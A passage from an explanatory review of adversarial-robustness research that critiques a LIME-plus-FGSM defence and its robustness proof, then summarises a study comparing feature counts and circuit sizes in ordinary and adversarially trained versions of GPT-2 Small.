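However, the training objective also includes adversarial training with FGSM, while the baseline network had none of the method's components. Adversarial training could therefore account for most or all of the improvement. A fair test would compare the full method with the same FGSM training without LIME. Wang and colleagues also tested only FGSM and PGD, not adaptive or gradient-free attacks.

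Under an FGSM attack of size 0.01, the refined network correctly classified 72.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but an average of 87.2% of pictures that had first been blurred or otherwise corrupted. Corruption normally makes classification harder, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

The accompanying proof doesn't establish robustness either. It calculates the minimum attack size with the gradients of flagged features set to zero, but training only makes them small. Suppose the correct class leads by 25 in a linear classifier, and the gradient of this lead is (3, 4) on two trusted pixels and 0.1 on each of 10,000 flagged ones. The formula ignores the flagged pixels and gives a minimum distance of 25/5 = 5. The full gradient has a length of √(25 + 100), or about 11.2, so an attacker can erase the lead by moving the input only about 2.2.

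### A robustly trained language model

Adversarial training may also simplify what happens inside a network. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 Small. Both received further training on the same billion tokens, but one was also trained to withstand small changes to the numbers that represent each token. Under attack, the prediction loss rose by 0.36 in the robust version and 1.64 in the ordinary one.

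Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on both versions and counted the features active at the relevant tokens. On indirect object identification, the robust version used 1,196 features, 26% fewer than the ordinary version's 1,612, and both versions got more than 99% of the answers right. On a second task, which requires predicting a year later than a given one, the robust version used 36% fewer features but also performed worse, so some of that reduction may reflect lost ability.

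Fewer features did not always mean a smaller circuit. For indirect object identification, the number of edges needed depended on how much of the model's performance the circuit had to recover:

| Performance recovered | Ordinary version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 85% | 1,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 90% | 4,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 95% | 16,000 edges | 2,000 edges |

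The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with other strengths of adversarial training and with a second collection of text. But all the experiments used one small model, and the versions could be compared at equal ability only on the first task. The attacks changed the token representations directly, often to values that no real word has, so the results don't show whether the robust version would be harder to mislead with an ordinary prompt.
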